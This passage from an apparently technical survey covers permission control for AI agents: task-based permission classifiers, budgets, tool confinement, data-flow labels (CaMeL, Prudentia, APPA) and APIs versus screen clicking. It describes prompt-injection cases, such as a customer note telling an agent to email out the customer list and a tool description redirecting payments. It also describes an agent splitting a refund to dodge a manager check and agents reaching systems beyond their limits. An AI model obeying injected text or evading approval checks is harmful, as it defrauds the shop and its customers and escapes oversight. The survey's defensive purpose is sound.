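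*Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further by authorising the exact operations that a task implies, including the values they use. Its system, PAuth, was tested on AgentDojo and on a separate deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. These results are encouraging, but they probably also reflect test tasks that were specific enough to turn into exact operations, unlike a request such as "Sort out this customer's complaint".

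### Predicting permissions from the task

In September 2026, Noyan published the most detailed evaluation of permissions computed when a task is assigned. It tests the system he proposed earlier, in which an agent gets a permission only if it falls within the department's ceiling, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and it does not create a dangerous combination that is banned.

The test uses Noyan's 600 synthetic office tasks from six departments. Each task is labeled with the fewest permissions it needs, out of 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. He gave the riskiest permissions a weight of 3, the middle group 2 and the safest 1, so the 15 permissions have a total weight of 31.

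Noyan compared three classifiers. The simplest is a standard statistical method based on word frequencies. The second, RoBERTa-large, is a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. He trained it for this task in about 14 minutes. He gave the third, Claude Haiku 4.5, only instructions and six examples.

| Result on 100 tasks | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
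|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given an unneeded permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied a needed permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Precision (share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over permission types) | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Average weight of unneeded permissions | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

RoBERTa-large gave agents less excess access, while Claude Haiku interfered with fewer tasks. They scored almost the same on a combined measure of precision and completeness (0.881 and 0.886). Noyan concludes that the classifier doesn't have to improve as agents become more capable, because it classifies the user's request, not the agent's behaviour.

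He then measured how much of the total weight each arrangement removed, compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. He used stricter cut-offs for this measurement, and with them RoBERTa-large still denied a needed permission on 21% of tasks.

| Layers in use | Weighted permissions removed |
|---|---|
| Department ceiling only | 27.9% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% |
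| All three | 84.4% |

The 84.4% figure is measured against giving every agent every permission, which few companies do. The department ceiling is a fairer baseline, and the classifier removed 78.3% of what the ceiling left. The score also rises when a system removes permissions that a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The ceiling's extra 0.2 points came entirely from two mistaken removals of this kind.

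However, the classifier was close to the best score it could usefully get. It left an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which only 0.53 was unnecessary, so even a perfect classifier would have removed no more than about 86% of the weight.

Wrong denials are the main obstacle to using it. Before the tests, Noyan set a standard for deployment that required precision of at least 0.90 and allowed needed permissions to be denied on fewer than 10% of tasks. None of the settings he tried met both conditions. The strictest raised precision to 0.941 but denied a needed permission on 27% of tasks. Using a fixed list of approved cases for external email brought the figure down to 18%, still well above the limit. These percentages are rough because there were only 100 test tasks. The true rate behind the 21% could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

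The bans on combinations added nothing measurable when the classifier was working. To see whether they would help if an attacker bypassed it, Noyan applied them directly to the department ceilings. The bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments and nothing in the other three. They also blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. Only one of these tasks used both halves of a banned combination. The rest were blocked because the agents had permission to use both. Noyan suggests blocking the second half only when an agent tries to use it after the first, but he hasn't tested this.

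Every task in the evaluation was legitimate, so it provides little evidence about attacks. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may have learned their habits instead of a general way to match permissions to tasks. The study gives good reason to try the classifier in observe-only mode, but not to let it stop people's work.

### Elastic least privilege

The designs so far limit what an agent may do, but they don't encourage it to choose the less powerful of two permitted options. Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, in which the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to an outer limit set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires and, until then, uses up part of a budget every minute. The budget refills slowly, and if it runs out, the borrowed permissions end. While planning, the agent can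 compare how much of the budget different permissions would use.

More powerful permissions cost more. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as the lethal trifecta, which here counts changing something as well as sending data out. Without an added charge for repeated requests, the cost is:

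cost per minute = total weight of borrowed permissions × 1 / (1 − φ)

φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session has already involved. With one of the three elements, the multiplier is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price. An element still counts after the agent has given up the permission, because the agent may remember what it read.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing build. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. An agent that reads for six minutes, then adds write access for six more at a rate slightly above 12, uses 93 units. Borrowing read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and their simulation isn't evidence that it works.

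They also simulate an injected agent that collects private code to publish it. The agent reads eight private repositories before the budget stops it, and the ban on the forbidden combination prevents it from publishing the code. The budget gives limited protection here because an agent can read a secret in seconds. An injected agent could also use up the budget and so block legitimate work.

The shop's helpdesk agent already reads private orders and strangers' emails, so paying a refund would complete the forbidden combination here too. The shop would need either an approved exception for each refund or a trusted way to pass a cleaned-up request to a separate session.

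A companion experiment tests whether agents respond to such information at all. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful, and any of the six can do the job. For instance, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds.

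In some runs, each tool's description included a label such as "administer, cost 9/10", which the agent could ignore. The labels reduced how often agents chose a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, by up to 19.3 percentage points, half the original rate. Irrelevant labels in the same format, giving response times, had no such effect, so the reduction was due to what the labels said and not just to the extra text.

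On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. The share of scenarios that agents completed without a powerful tool then rose on seven of the eight models, in the best case from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even in that case, the agent used a powerful tool or didn't finish in almost half the scenarios.

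Labels are therefore an easy addition to enforcement, but they can't adequately replace it. They also have to come from someone trustworthy, since the maker of a malicious tool would have reason to label it harmless. The experiment didn't include budgets or expiring loans, so those parts of elastic least privilege remain untested.

### Wrong denials, ambiguous tasks and manipulated requests

A policy that blocks every action stops every attack, so the rate of successful attacks should be reported with a count of wrong denials. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring both, along with delay, the number of approvals, the effort of writing policies and resistance to attacks adapted to the defence. Wrong denials also lead users to work around the system, as a tight ceiling does.

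Ambiguous tasks make wrong denials more likely. "Sort out this customer's complaint" might require a refund, a replacement or just an apology, and nobody can tell which before reading the complaint. If a system fixes permissions at the start and allows all three, the agent has more access than it needs. If it allows only an apology, the agent can't pay a refund the customer is owed. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent would first get permission to read the complaint and the order, then propose a remedy and ask for any further permission it needs. This seems the best approach for unclear requests, though it requires one more decision from a person who may be tired of approving things.

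An attacker can also try to influence the policy itself. Suppose the worker pastes the customer's whole email into the task box, and the email includes the sentence "Export the customer list so that I can check my details." Noyan warns that if an attacker had manipulated the task description, his classifier would follow it and grant too many permissions. Computing permissions before the agent reads anything wouldn't help, because the hostile text is already part of the task.

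Progent's approval step doesn't reliably catch this either, since its model writes the first policy from the user's task. A fixed ceiling does help. If the shop never lets helpdesk agents export customer data, a manipulated task can't change that. The pasted text could still lead the agent to do something within the ceiling, such as refund another order. A helpdesk program could reduce this risk by taking the order number from the ticket and treating pasted text as information, without letting it define the task.

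### Permitted calls that add up to harm

The refund rule has a loophole. An agent can avoid the manager check by refunding 100 dollars on order 4431 and then another 80. Both refunds are for the right order and neither exceeds 100. An agent might try this without being malicious, because splitting the refund is an obvious way to finish the task if the enforcement point returns "amounts above 100 need a manager".

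The shop can fix the rule by including the history:

```
ask    if refunded_so_far + amount > 100
```

The first refund of 100 dollars is still allowed, but the second brings the total to 180, so it goes to the manager. All the shop's agents have to share one total, and the shop has to choose which refunds to add up. A total per order doesn't stop an agent from refunding 100 dollars on each of 50 orders when the worker has asked it to clear a backlog, so the shop may want a daily total as well.

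Other harmful sequences involve different tools. For example, a policy may allow an agent to read a confidential file and later to send an email. Surapani and colleagues want enforcement to consider the sequence of calls as well as each call, and they identify limits on accumulated effects as one of the main unsolved problems. Rules that track where data goes can be more precise than a ban on reading confidential files and then sending email.

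### Counting the effects that remain possible

An attack test records how one model responded to a particular set of attacks. Suppose a shop sends 100 hostile emails to two agents and neither obeys any of them. One agent can refund any of 5,000 open orders, while the other can refund only order 4417. Both have a measured attack success rate of zero, but the first could still make 4,999 refunds that nobody approved. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of about 3%, so an attacker who sends more emails could still succeed.

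Counting what an agent could still do under a policy matters more as models get better at resisting known attacks. Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack in its tests even without permission checks, so nearly any policy would look excellent when tested with them. The count would distinguish a narrow policy from a broad one even if the model never misbehaved during the test.

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a comparison of two sets:

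effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy approves

Enforcement is incomplete if the agent can still cause effects that it isn't authorised to cause. A proposed test would give each task an explicit grant, let the agent choose its own plan, and record which resources it accessed and what it changed. The test would also introduce timeouts, revoked permissions and simultaneous requests, because a run without them may not reveal the faults they cause. The results would distinguish requests that the system blocked, violations that it let through and permitted plans that it wrongly rejected.

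*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. If an agent finishes a refund at 11:00 and its token lasts until 11:10, every call may have been correctly authorised, but the agent has ten minutes of access it doesn't need.

Noyan's weighted measure is a rough version of this count. It measures how many risky permissions an agent keeps, but gives permission to read a database the same weight whether the database contains ten orders or the whole customer list. A better count would include the number of records the agent can reach, the amount of money it can move and the people it can contact. Some effects will be hard to list, especially those in external services that testers can't inspect, but even an incomplete list would show the shop that its agent can refund 4,999 orders it has no reason to touch.

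## Confining the program and tracking the data

A check on tool calls can stop the agent from refunding the wrong order, but it misses two kinds of harm. Every tool is a program that can open files or contact other computers while it runs, without making another tool call. The check also doesn't track where data came from. If the agent reads the customer list with permission and then tries to email text from it, nothing in the email call shows that the text came from that list.

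*Confinement* limits which files, computers and secrets a running program can reach, whatever it tries to do. *Information-flow control* labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it, then checks the labels before the data goes anywhere.

### Putting a boundary around a tool

Suppose the shop adds an MCP server that examines customers' photos of damaged goods, and runs it on the worker's computer. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues point out in *AgentBound* (2025) that many MCP servers run with all the privileges of the agent host. The photo tool could therefore read the worker's other files and send them anywhere, while the enforcement point received only a request to examine a photo.

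The host can confine the tool in four steps:

1. It starts the tool as a separate process inside a *container*, an environment with its own view of the computer's files and network.
2. It makes one folder visible in the container, the one with the photos, and lets the tool read it but not change it.
3. It allows connections to the service that stores the photos and blocks all others.
4. It leaves the key for that service with an intermediary outside the container. The tool sends its requests without a key, and the intermediary adds it.

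If one step fails, another can still protect the data. Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that tries to steal a private login key from the computer it runs on. Without confinement, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could still read the key but couldn't send it. With the folder limits in place, it couldn't read the key.

The intermediary matters because a container doesn't protect a secret that the tool needs for its work. If the host gives the photo tool a key, anyone who compromises the tool gets the key too. MiniScope, the system that looks for the smallest set of permissions covering a plan, avoids this. Zhou and Zhang describe how it forwards the agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a credential it could reuse elsewhere, so the agent has no such credential to leak. The agent can still ask the intermediary for five extra refunds, so the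 intermediary has to check requests before forwarding them.

Limits on folders can fail because a file name in a permitted folder can be a link to a file somewhere else. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a 2026 system for confining coding agents that addresses this problem. ZTAC works out what a name refers to before it decides whether to allow an operation, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that same object.

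In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had reached systems outside their intended limits during tests. An organisation should therefore test its own agent restrictions before relying on them.

### AgentBound and MCP servers

AgentBound applies this kind of boundary to MCP servers without changing their code. Each server comes with a *manifest*, a list of the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or opening network connections. The list uses terms from Android's permissions. Before the server starts, the user makes each entry specific, such as "this folder, read-only" or "this website". AgentBound then runs the server in a container that allows only that access.

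A manifest's protection comes mostly from its specific entries, such as which folders a server may read and which websites it may contact. Bühler and colleagues had a language model write manifests for 296 of the most popular servers. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access and 74.1% need to read files, so at least 57% need both. A manifest that granted both without naming a folder or a website would let the server read any file and send it to anyone.

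The main accuracy figure for the generated manifests, 80.9%, is based on only 21 developer verdicts. Bühler and colleagues asked the developers of 96 servers to review the manifests. Seventeen accepted theirs, four rejected them, four were still discussing them, and about 71 never answered. With so few verdicts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 60% to 92%, even if the developers who answered were typical.

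In a second, more reassuring check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests matched theirs exactly for 28. Of the 29 differences in the rest, 23 were permissions that the model had left out. A missing permission may stop a server from working, but it doesn't expose anything.

The researchers also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that AgentBound stops the attacks in eight, fails in five, and stops only some of the attacks in the last. The successes include a maps server that secretly swapped its normal web address for an attacker's. One failure was a server for telling the time, whose description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. The payment went through a permitted connection, so AgentBound did not block it.

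The boundary adds very little delay. Reading a file or fetching a web page took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. Starting a server took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, which a user would hardly notice next to the time the model takes to answer.

A bigger problem is that the server's developer would write the manifest. In these tests, the researchers wrote the manifests themselves or generated them from harmless versions of the servers. Under their proposal, the manifest comes bundled with the server, so a malicious developer could request access to every file and website. The user would then have to notice and refuse, on a consent screen much like the ones people tend to accept without reading. If an administrator reviewed manifests and set the allowed folders and websites in advance, this would become a platform-level limit.

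### ceLLMate and the requests behind the clicks

An agent that works in the worker's browser clicks on spots on the screen instead of calling a named tool such as `issue_refund`, and the same spot may be a "refund" button on one page and a "delete" button on the next. A rule about clicks is therefore close to useless, and a rule about which websites the agent may visit is little better. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from opening a website directly, but it reached the site through a search engine.

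Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request to the website's server before an order or an account changes. ceLLMate checks those requests:

1. The website publishes an *agent sitemap*, a list of the requests that matter for security and what each one does.
2. The website, an administrator or another trusted party writes policies about those actions, such as "allow purchases up to a set amount".
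3. A language model picks the policies that the task needs. It works from the user's request and the policy descriptions alone, so text on a web page can't influence it.
4. The user confirms or adjusts the choice, and a browser extension checks every request against it until she changes it.

The commerce service's map might list one request that shows an order, another that issues a refund and a third that exports the customer list. If the task is "Refund order 4417", the extension would allow the first two and refuse the export, whichever buttons the agent clicked. The commerce service can't distinguish an agent in a logged-in browser from the worker, but the extension can, because it can identify the agent's browser session.

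To test ceLLMate's blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts for GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. Each script carried out one attack, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key, as though the attacker already had full control of the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This tests a boundary better than sending hostile text to a model, because the result doesn't depend on whether the text manipulates the model. But all 12 attacks needed actions that the policy ruled out, so the test didn't cover misuse of allowed actions. An agent with permission to comment could still post something harmful.

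Choosing the policies is less reliable than enforcing them. Three leading models of late 2025 chose exactly the right set of policies for at least 94% of tasks on shopping, travel and code-sharing sites. On shopping tasks where they also had to fill in a value, such as a spending limit, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart because the task mentioned a price.

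The slowdown grows with the length of the map. A run of 11 page actions took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 with a map of 100 entries and 16.02 with 300. Writing the map is a bigger burden than the slowdown. Meng and colleagues built one by hand for 51 of GitLab's operations, and they expect websites to write and maintain their own. If a site leaves out an entry, its users have only the protection they have today. ceLLMate also can't yet interpret WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates.

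ceLLMate is designed not to track data. If the agent reads a hostile note and then makes a request that the policy permits, ceLLMate has no record that the note led to the request.

### Labels that record where data came from

Information-flow control supplies that record. It implements the map that Surapani and colleagues keep of where content came from. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of information-flow control in 1976, long before AI agents.

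In the version that Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a label records whether the data is trusted and who may receive it. The shop's labels might look like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Price on order 4417 | Yes | Worker, manager, customer |
| Customer's note on the order | No | Worker, manager, customer |
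| Customer list | No, customers typed parts of it | Worker, manager |

When the agent produces something from two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result *z* is trusted only if both were. Only people who may receive both may receive the result:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the note on the order tells the assistant to email the customer list to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The shop allows it to read the list, because it sometimes has to look up an account, and to send email, because customers expect a reply. A rule that considers each call separately would allow both. The labels add a condition on the second one, that every recipient must be among the data's permitted readers:

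recipients ⊆ readers(data)

The outside address isn't permitted to read the customer list, so the system refuses to send the list there. It could still send the customer a confirmation containing only the price and the order number, which a ban on the whole combination would have prevented.

Sometimes the worker has a good reason to send the list outside the shop, perhaps to the shop's accountant. Kolluri and colleagues therefore also allow a transfer if the agent decided on it before reading anything untrusted, as it would if the worker had asked for the transfer directly. In the attack, the agent got the idea from the note, so the exception doesn't apply.

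The same rules hinder ordinary work because they also require a trusted decision for actions with real consequences, such as a refund. Once the agent has read the customer's note, all its later decisions count as untrusted, so it can't refund the cracked kettle without asking someone.

### CaMeL's separate plan

One way out is to keep the note away from the part of the system that makes the decisions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models. A *privileged* model turns the user's request into a plan, and a *quarantined* model deals with untrusted text in isolation. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, call this approach "solution as code", because the plan is a short program. For the kettle, it might read:

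```
order  = get_order(4417)
reason = quarantined_model("What went wrong?", order.note)
issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
send_email(order.customer, confirmation(order.id, reason))
```

1. The privileged model writes these lines from the worker's request. It never sees the note.
2. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the order and stores it with labels attached.
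3. The quarantined model reads the note and returns a reason, which keeps the note's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function, which looks at the tool and the labelled arguments, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

An instruction hidden in the note can put something false or silly in `reason`, but it can't add a line that exports the customer list. If the plan did go wrong, the policy functions could still block some unsafe calls.

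This protection reduces flexibility. In CaMeL, as Kolluri and colleagues describe it, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. That works well for "Refund order 4417" but not for "Sort out this customer's complaint", because the right plan depends on what the complaint says. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this type, including CaMeL, have cut the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They add that the comparison is a little unfair, because it lets the unprotected agent take any action without approval, which few companies would do.

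CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole run, such as "every refund is eventually followed by a message to the customer". *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan against such rules before the plan runs.

### Prudentia and fewer interruptions

Fides, a Microsoft system, relaxes the separation. Its planning model can't see untrusted text at first, but it may choose to open a piece of it. From then on its decisions count as untrusted, and it needs approval for anything consequential. In 2026, Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of Fides to make that choice more carefully. Prudentia changes three things:

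- The planning model knows the labels and the policies, so it can avoid steps that will need approval.
- Before opening untrusted text, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.
- It can ask the user to *endorse* the text, meaning to vouch for it, instead of approving each action that follows.

If an email contains ten errands, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately.

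Kolluri and colleagues tested four designs on AgentDojo. They counted the tasks that each finished with no human help, and the approvals needed across all the tasks that it finished when help was available. The results for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, were:

| Design | Finished without help | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
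| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

(The last figure follows from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.) On this model, Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than Fides. On the newer o4-mini, it needed about half as many (19.2 against 36.8) but finished slightly fewer tasks when it could ask for help (73.2% against 75.7%).

These results are good evidence that labels can reduce the number of questions an agent asks, a benefit that comparing only finished tasks would not show. They are weaker evidence about security. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would catch any harmful action that reached the approval stage, so no attack on AgentDojo could succeed. That is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. Fewer questions might make people more careful, but endorsement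 also makes a mistake more harmful, because a user who vouches for a hostile email has approved everything the agent does as a result.

On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for any approvals. Attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. But the agent's tasks were to comment on a post or vote for it, and labels work best on tasks like these, which don't require reading the post. The attack rates also depend on which cases are counted. Kolluri and colleagues counted every case in which the agent strayed from its task, while Meng and colleagues, who ran WASP themselves, counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's goal and got rates below 17%.

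### When labels spread too far

The agent may have to look in the customer list to find the kettle customer's email address. Only the worker and the manager may read the list, so once the agent has read it, only they may read anything the agent writes. The agent then can't tell the customer that it has issued the refund.

Reading more won't fix this. After a series of reads, the permitted readers are:

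R₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Each new read can shrink the set but never enlarge it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) proves that further reads cannot clear this kind of block.

APPA instead gives a blocked agent a list of permitted ways forward. For the customer's email, these might be:

- **An exception for one call.** The manager, a fixed rule or another model approves this exact email. The approval doesn't change the labels and can't be used for a second message. The shop decides beforehand which exceptions each of them may grant.
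- **A trusted transformation.** A small program extracts this customer's address from the list and gives the result its own label.
- **An isolated branch.** A temporary copy of the agent reads the list and returns only an answer in a fixed form. The main agent's labels stay as they were.

A branch can handle the customer's note in the same way, by reading it and returning only "broken", "late" or "wrong item". A hostile note can still make it return "broken" for a kettle that works, because restricting the form of an answer doesn't make it true. Zhou and Zhang give a more worrying example, in which the workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". If a source with no right to approve anything answers "yes", the workflow could send confidential data out of the company. Branches also can't undo what they do, so deleting the temporary copy doesn't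 recall an email it has sent.

The timing of the check matters too. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call. A system that checks the agent's labels before the call would allow it, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet, and the labels change only after the email is sent. APPA therefore works out what the labels would be after the read and refuses the call if they wouldn't allow the recipient. If it allows the call, it checks what the tool returned before the agent sees it, in case the tool's description was wrong.

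Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes. APPA kept between 64.2% and 91% of the agent's usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes. The corresponding author works for the software company Archestra. The design should prevent every attack when its labels and exceptions are right, so the wide range in usefulness is probably more informative for a company considering APPA. Some kinds of work suffered noticeably, even with several ways around a block.

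### Wrong labels and trusted tools

All of these systems depend on someone labeling the data correctly. The shop's software might mark the whole order record as trusted because it comes from the shop's own database, but then the instructions in the record's hostile note would count as trusted too. Marking the whole record as untrusted would make the price untrusted as well, and every refund would need approval. The shop therefore has to label each field separately, for every tool, and update the labels when a tool starts returning something new.

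Some of the labelling can be automated, but each method can fail in its own way. Fides relies on trusted code around each tool to attach the labels, as Zhou and Zhang explain. SafeFlow, a 2026 system for groups of agents, has a model annotate the risks, so the model's mistakes end up in the labels. APPA lets a company start with unlabelled tools. It marks their output as unknown and works out a label only when a later check needs one. If it can't, it refuses the call, so missing labels can block work but don't reduce safety.

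Labels also work only within the system that maintains them. An agent that passes on a summary may not pass on its restrictions. Another 2026 design, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels, so that the second agent's planner doesn't mistake the data for instructions. A system called GAAP records what agents have already disclosed, to account for those that disclose a little in each of many tasks. Neither system can attach a label to an email that has already reached the customer's inbox.

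CaMeL, Fides and Prudentia also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' own code are trustworthy. A malicious photo tool could send customers' pictures to its developer from within its own code, without any label being checked. Confinement would prevent this if the shop had blocked the developer's address. Labels also don't correct ordinary mistakes. If an agent misreads the worker's request and refunds order 4471, the decision still counts as trusted and passes every label check.

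The time server with the altered description gets past both kinds of defence. AgentBound lets the redirected payment through because the connection is permitted. Kolluri and colleagues exclude such attacks from Prudentia's guarantees because its design assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The simplest remedy is probably a rule on the payment itself, such as a list of approved recipients that the agent can't edit.

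## Access through governed APIs

A list of approved recipients can stop a redirected payment only if the software enforcing the list can find the recipient in the agent's request. A call to a payment tool includes the recipient as an argument, but an agent using a mouse pointer on a payment page sends only a click at some point on the screen.

An agent's tool call typically ends in a call to an *API* (application programming interface), a set of operations that a service offers to other programs. In *screen automation*, the agent instead reads an application's screen and imitates clicking and typing. Under *governed access*, a resource platform lets agents in only through interfaces that it defines, meters, logs and can withdraw. These are nearly always APIs, or MCP tools that pass the agent's calls on to an API.

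### One refund by screen and by API

Suppose the worker types "Refund order 4417" and the agent uses her browser:

1. The host sends the model a picture of the commerce service's home page.
2. The model finds the search box and replies with a position to click and the text "4417".
3. The host clicks and types, then sends a new picture.
4. The model opens the order, finds the "Refund" button, enters 60 dollars and confirms, with a new picture after each step.
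5. The model reads the last page to find out whether the refund went through.

With an API, the agent looks up the order in one call and pays in another:

```
issue_refund(order = 4417, amount = 60.00, currency = "USD")
```

The customer gets the same 60 dollars either way, but the API gives the shop and the commerce service much more information to base a rule on.

| | Through the screen | Through the API |
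|---|---|---|
| Operation | A click at a point on a page | `issue_refund` |
| Arguments | Text typed into some box | An order number and an amount, each in its own field |
| Scope | Everything the worker's session allows | Whatever the agent's token allows |
| Rate limit | Counts her requests and the agent's together | Can count this agent's refunds alone |
| Log entry | Her account opened some pages and paid a refund | Agent, worker, order, amount and result |
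| Withdrawing access | End her session | Cancel the agent's token, or remove the operation |

The right-hand column describes a well-built API with delegated tokens, not one that accepts the worker's own.

Rate limits and ceilings on each transaction together limit the damage. If the service allows the agent ten refunds an hour of up to 100 dollars each, and the shop takes two hours to notice an attack and cancel the token, the shop can lose at most 2,000 dollars through refunds. Many payment APIs also accept a label for each request and count repeated requests with the same label only once. An agent that doesn't receive a confirmation can then try again without paying the customer twice. If it were using a website instead, it would have to work out from the page whether its first click had worked.

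### Policies need tools with defined meanings

Christodorescu and colleagues consider the task "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Under least privilege, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. One line is enough to write this rule if the agent has a tool called `comment` that takes an issue number. If the agent clicks through the website instead, someone first has to establish which comment box belongs to issue 745, and a page redesign may make the answer wrong.

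They add that writing the policy in terms of the user's intentions doesn't solve this, because there may then be nothing concrete to enforce. Android's permissions worked for ordinary apps because they apply at the point where an app asks the system for something recognisable, such as the camera. Agents that operate the screen often have no such point.

The lack of a documented API also limits defences that depend on one. Progent's rules refer to the arguments of tool calls, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that designs like CaMeL assume a set of tools with clear meanings. ceLLMate avoids the problem only where someone has mapped a site's requests, in effect documenting its API.

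### Success, steps and errors

Engineers used to recommend APIs mainly because agents were bad at using screens. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) makes the case in general terms: an API agent can often finish a task in one call, while a screen agent has to open menus, type and click, which costs time and computation. (GUI stands for graphical user interface.)

*UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of business software tasks, compared the number of steps taken by screen agents and people. Simple tasks took people an average of 5.6 steps and screen agents 1.5 to 3.3 times as many. Complex tasks took people an average of 41.4 steps and screen agents 1.2 to 2.1 times as many. Two computer-use models of the time, from Anthropic and OpenAI, completed 66.7% and 70.3% of the simple tasks but only about 10% of the complex ones.

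The number of steps alone could explain most of that drop. If every step is equally likely to go wrong, a 70% success rate over 5.6 steps implies a rate of about 7% over 41.4 steps. Replacing a dozen clicks with one call should therefore prevent errors as well as save time.

Direct comparisons are less favourable to APIs than this suggests. *MCPWorld* (2025) tested agents with only the screen, only MCP tools, and both. *UFO2* (2025) added API actions to a screen agent for Windows and ran it with two OpenAI models.

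| Test | Screen only | API or MCP only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPWorld* | 70.65% | 53.23% | 75.12% |
| *UFO2*, GPT-4o | 16.3% | – | 22.4% |
| *UFO2*, o1 | 16.3% | – | 24.5% |

In *MCPWorld*, the agents that had only MCP tools did worst, perhaps because the tools didn't cover everything the tasks required. But their success rate fell less as tasks got more complex, by 23.01% compared with 54.85% for the screen-only agents. Giving agents MCP tools as well as screen access didn't always help, and it lowered the success rate on tasks that took five to ten steps on screen.

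The proportionally large gains in *UFO2* may amount to only three or four more completed tasks, since the percentages are consistent with a set of just 49. The reduction in steps is more striking. With o1, the average fell from 16.0 to 6.6 because the model used API calls to skip whole stretches of clicking. With GPT-4o, it fell only from 13.8 to 12.9, so an API saves few steps if the model doesn't use it well.

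Those models are old now, and the gap in success has since nearly closed. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) tested the same Gemini Flash models through a screen and through a text API, with the same inputs and software operations in both cases. Across four competitions, the two scored within four points of each other, and the screen did better in two. In one competition that the API won, it scored 67.4% and the screen 63.4%. The paper also cites other 2026 work in which the strongest agents did as well or better through screens.

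So the argument that agents can't manage screens mostly no longer holds. Efficiency may still differ, according to the paper, and step counts measure it only roughly because some steps use more resources than others. But these experiments measured whether the agent finished its task, not what else it could have done along the way, which is where the refund API and the worker's browser differ most.

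### App Functions and Computer Control on Android

With Android's *App Functions*, an app's developer declares particular functions, such as creating a note or ordering a ride, and gives each one a description and typed arguments. Android indexes these functions so that an agent can look up what the installed apps offer, choose a function, and ask the system to run it. The agent needs a special permission, which Android doesn't give to ordinary apps.

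*Computer Control* covers apps whose developers haven't declared a suitable function. Android opens the app on a separate virtual display, and an authorised agent reads that display and sends taps and text to it. The user can keep using the phone while this happens.

If the commerce service had a phone app with a refund function, Android could apply a rule to the order number and the amount, because both would pass through the system in labelled fields. Under Computer Control, Android can restrict which agents get a virtual display and which apps they open on it. It can also end the session, but it can't readily distinguish a tap on "Refund" from a tap on "Back".

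App Functions depend on developers to choose what to expose and to maintain it. Computer Control works without developers' help, which makes it more useful at first but harder to govern. Google and phone makers decide which agents may use either one, and an EU decision on Android addresses that power.

### Headless 360 and Action Fabric

Companies that sell business software faced the same choice in 2026. Their customers wanted to use other companies' agents, which could either click through the software's interface or call its API.

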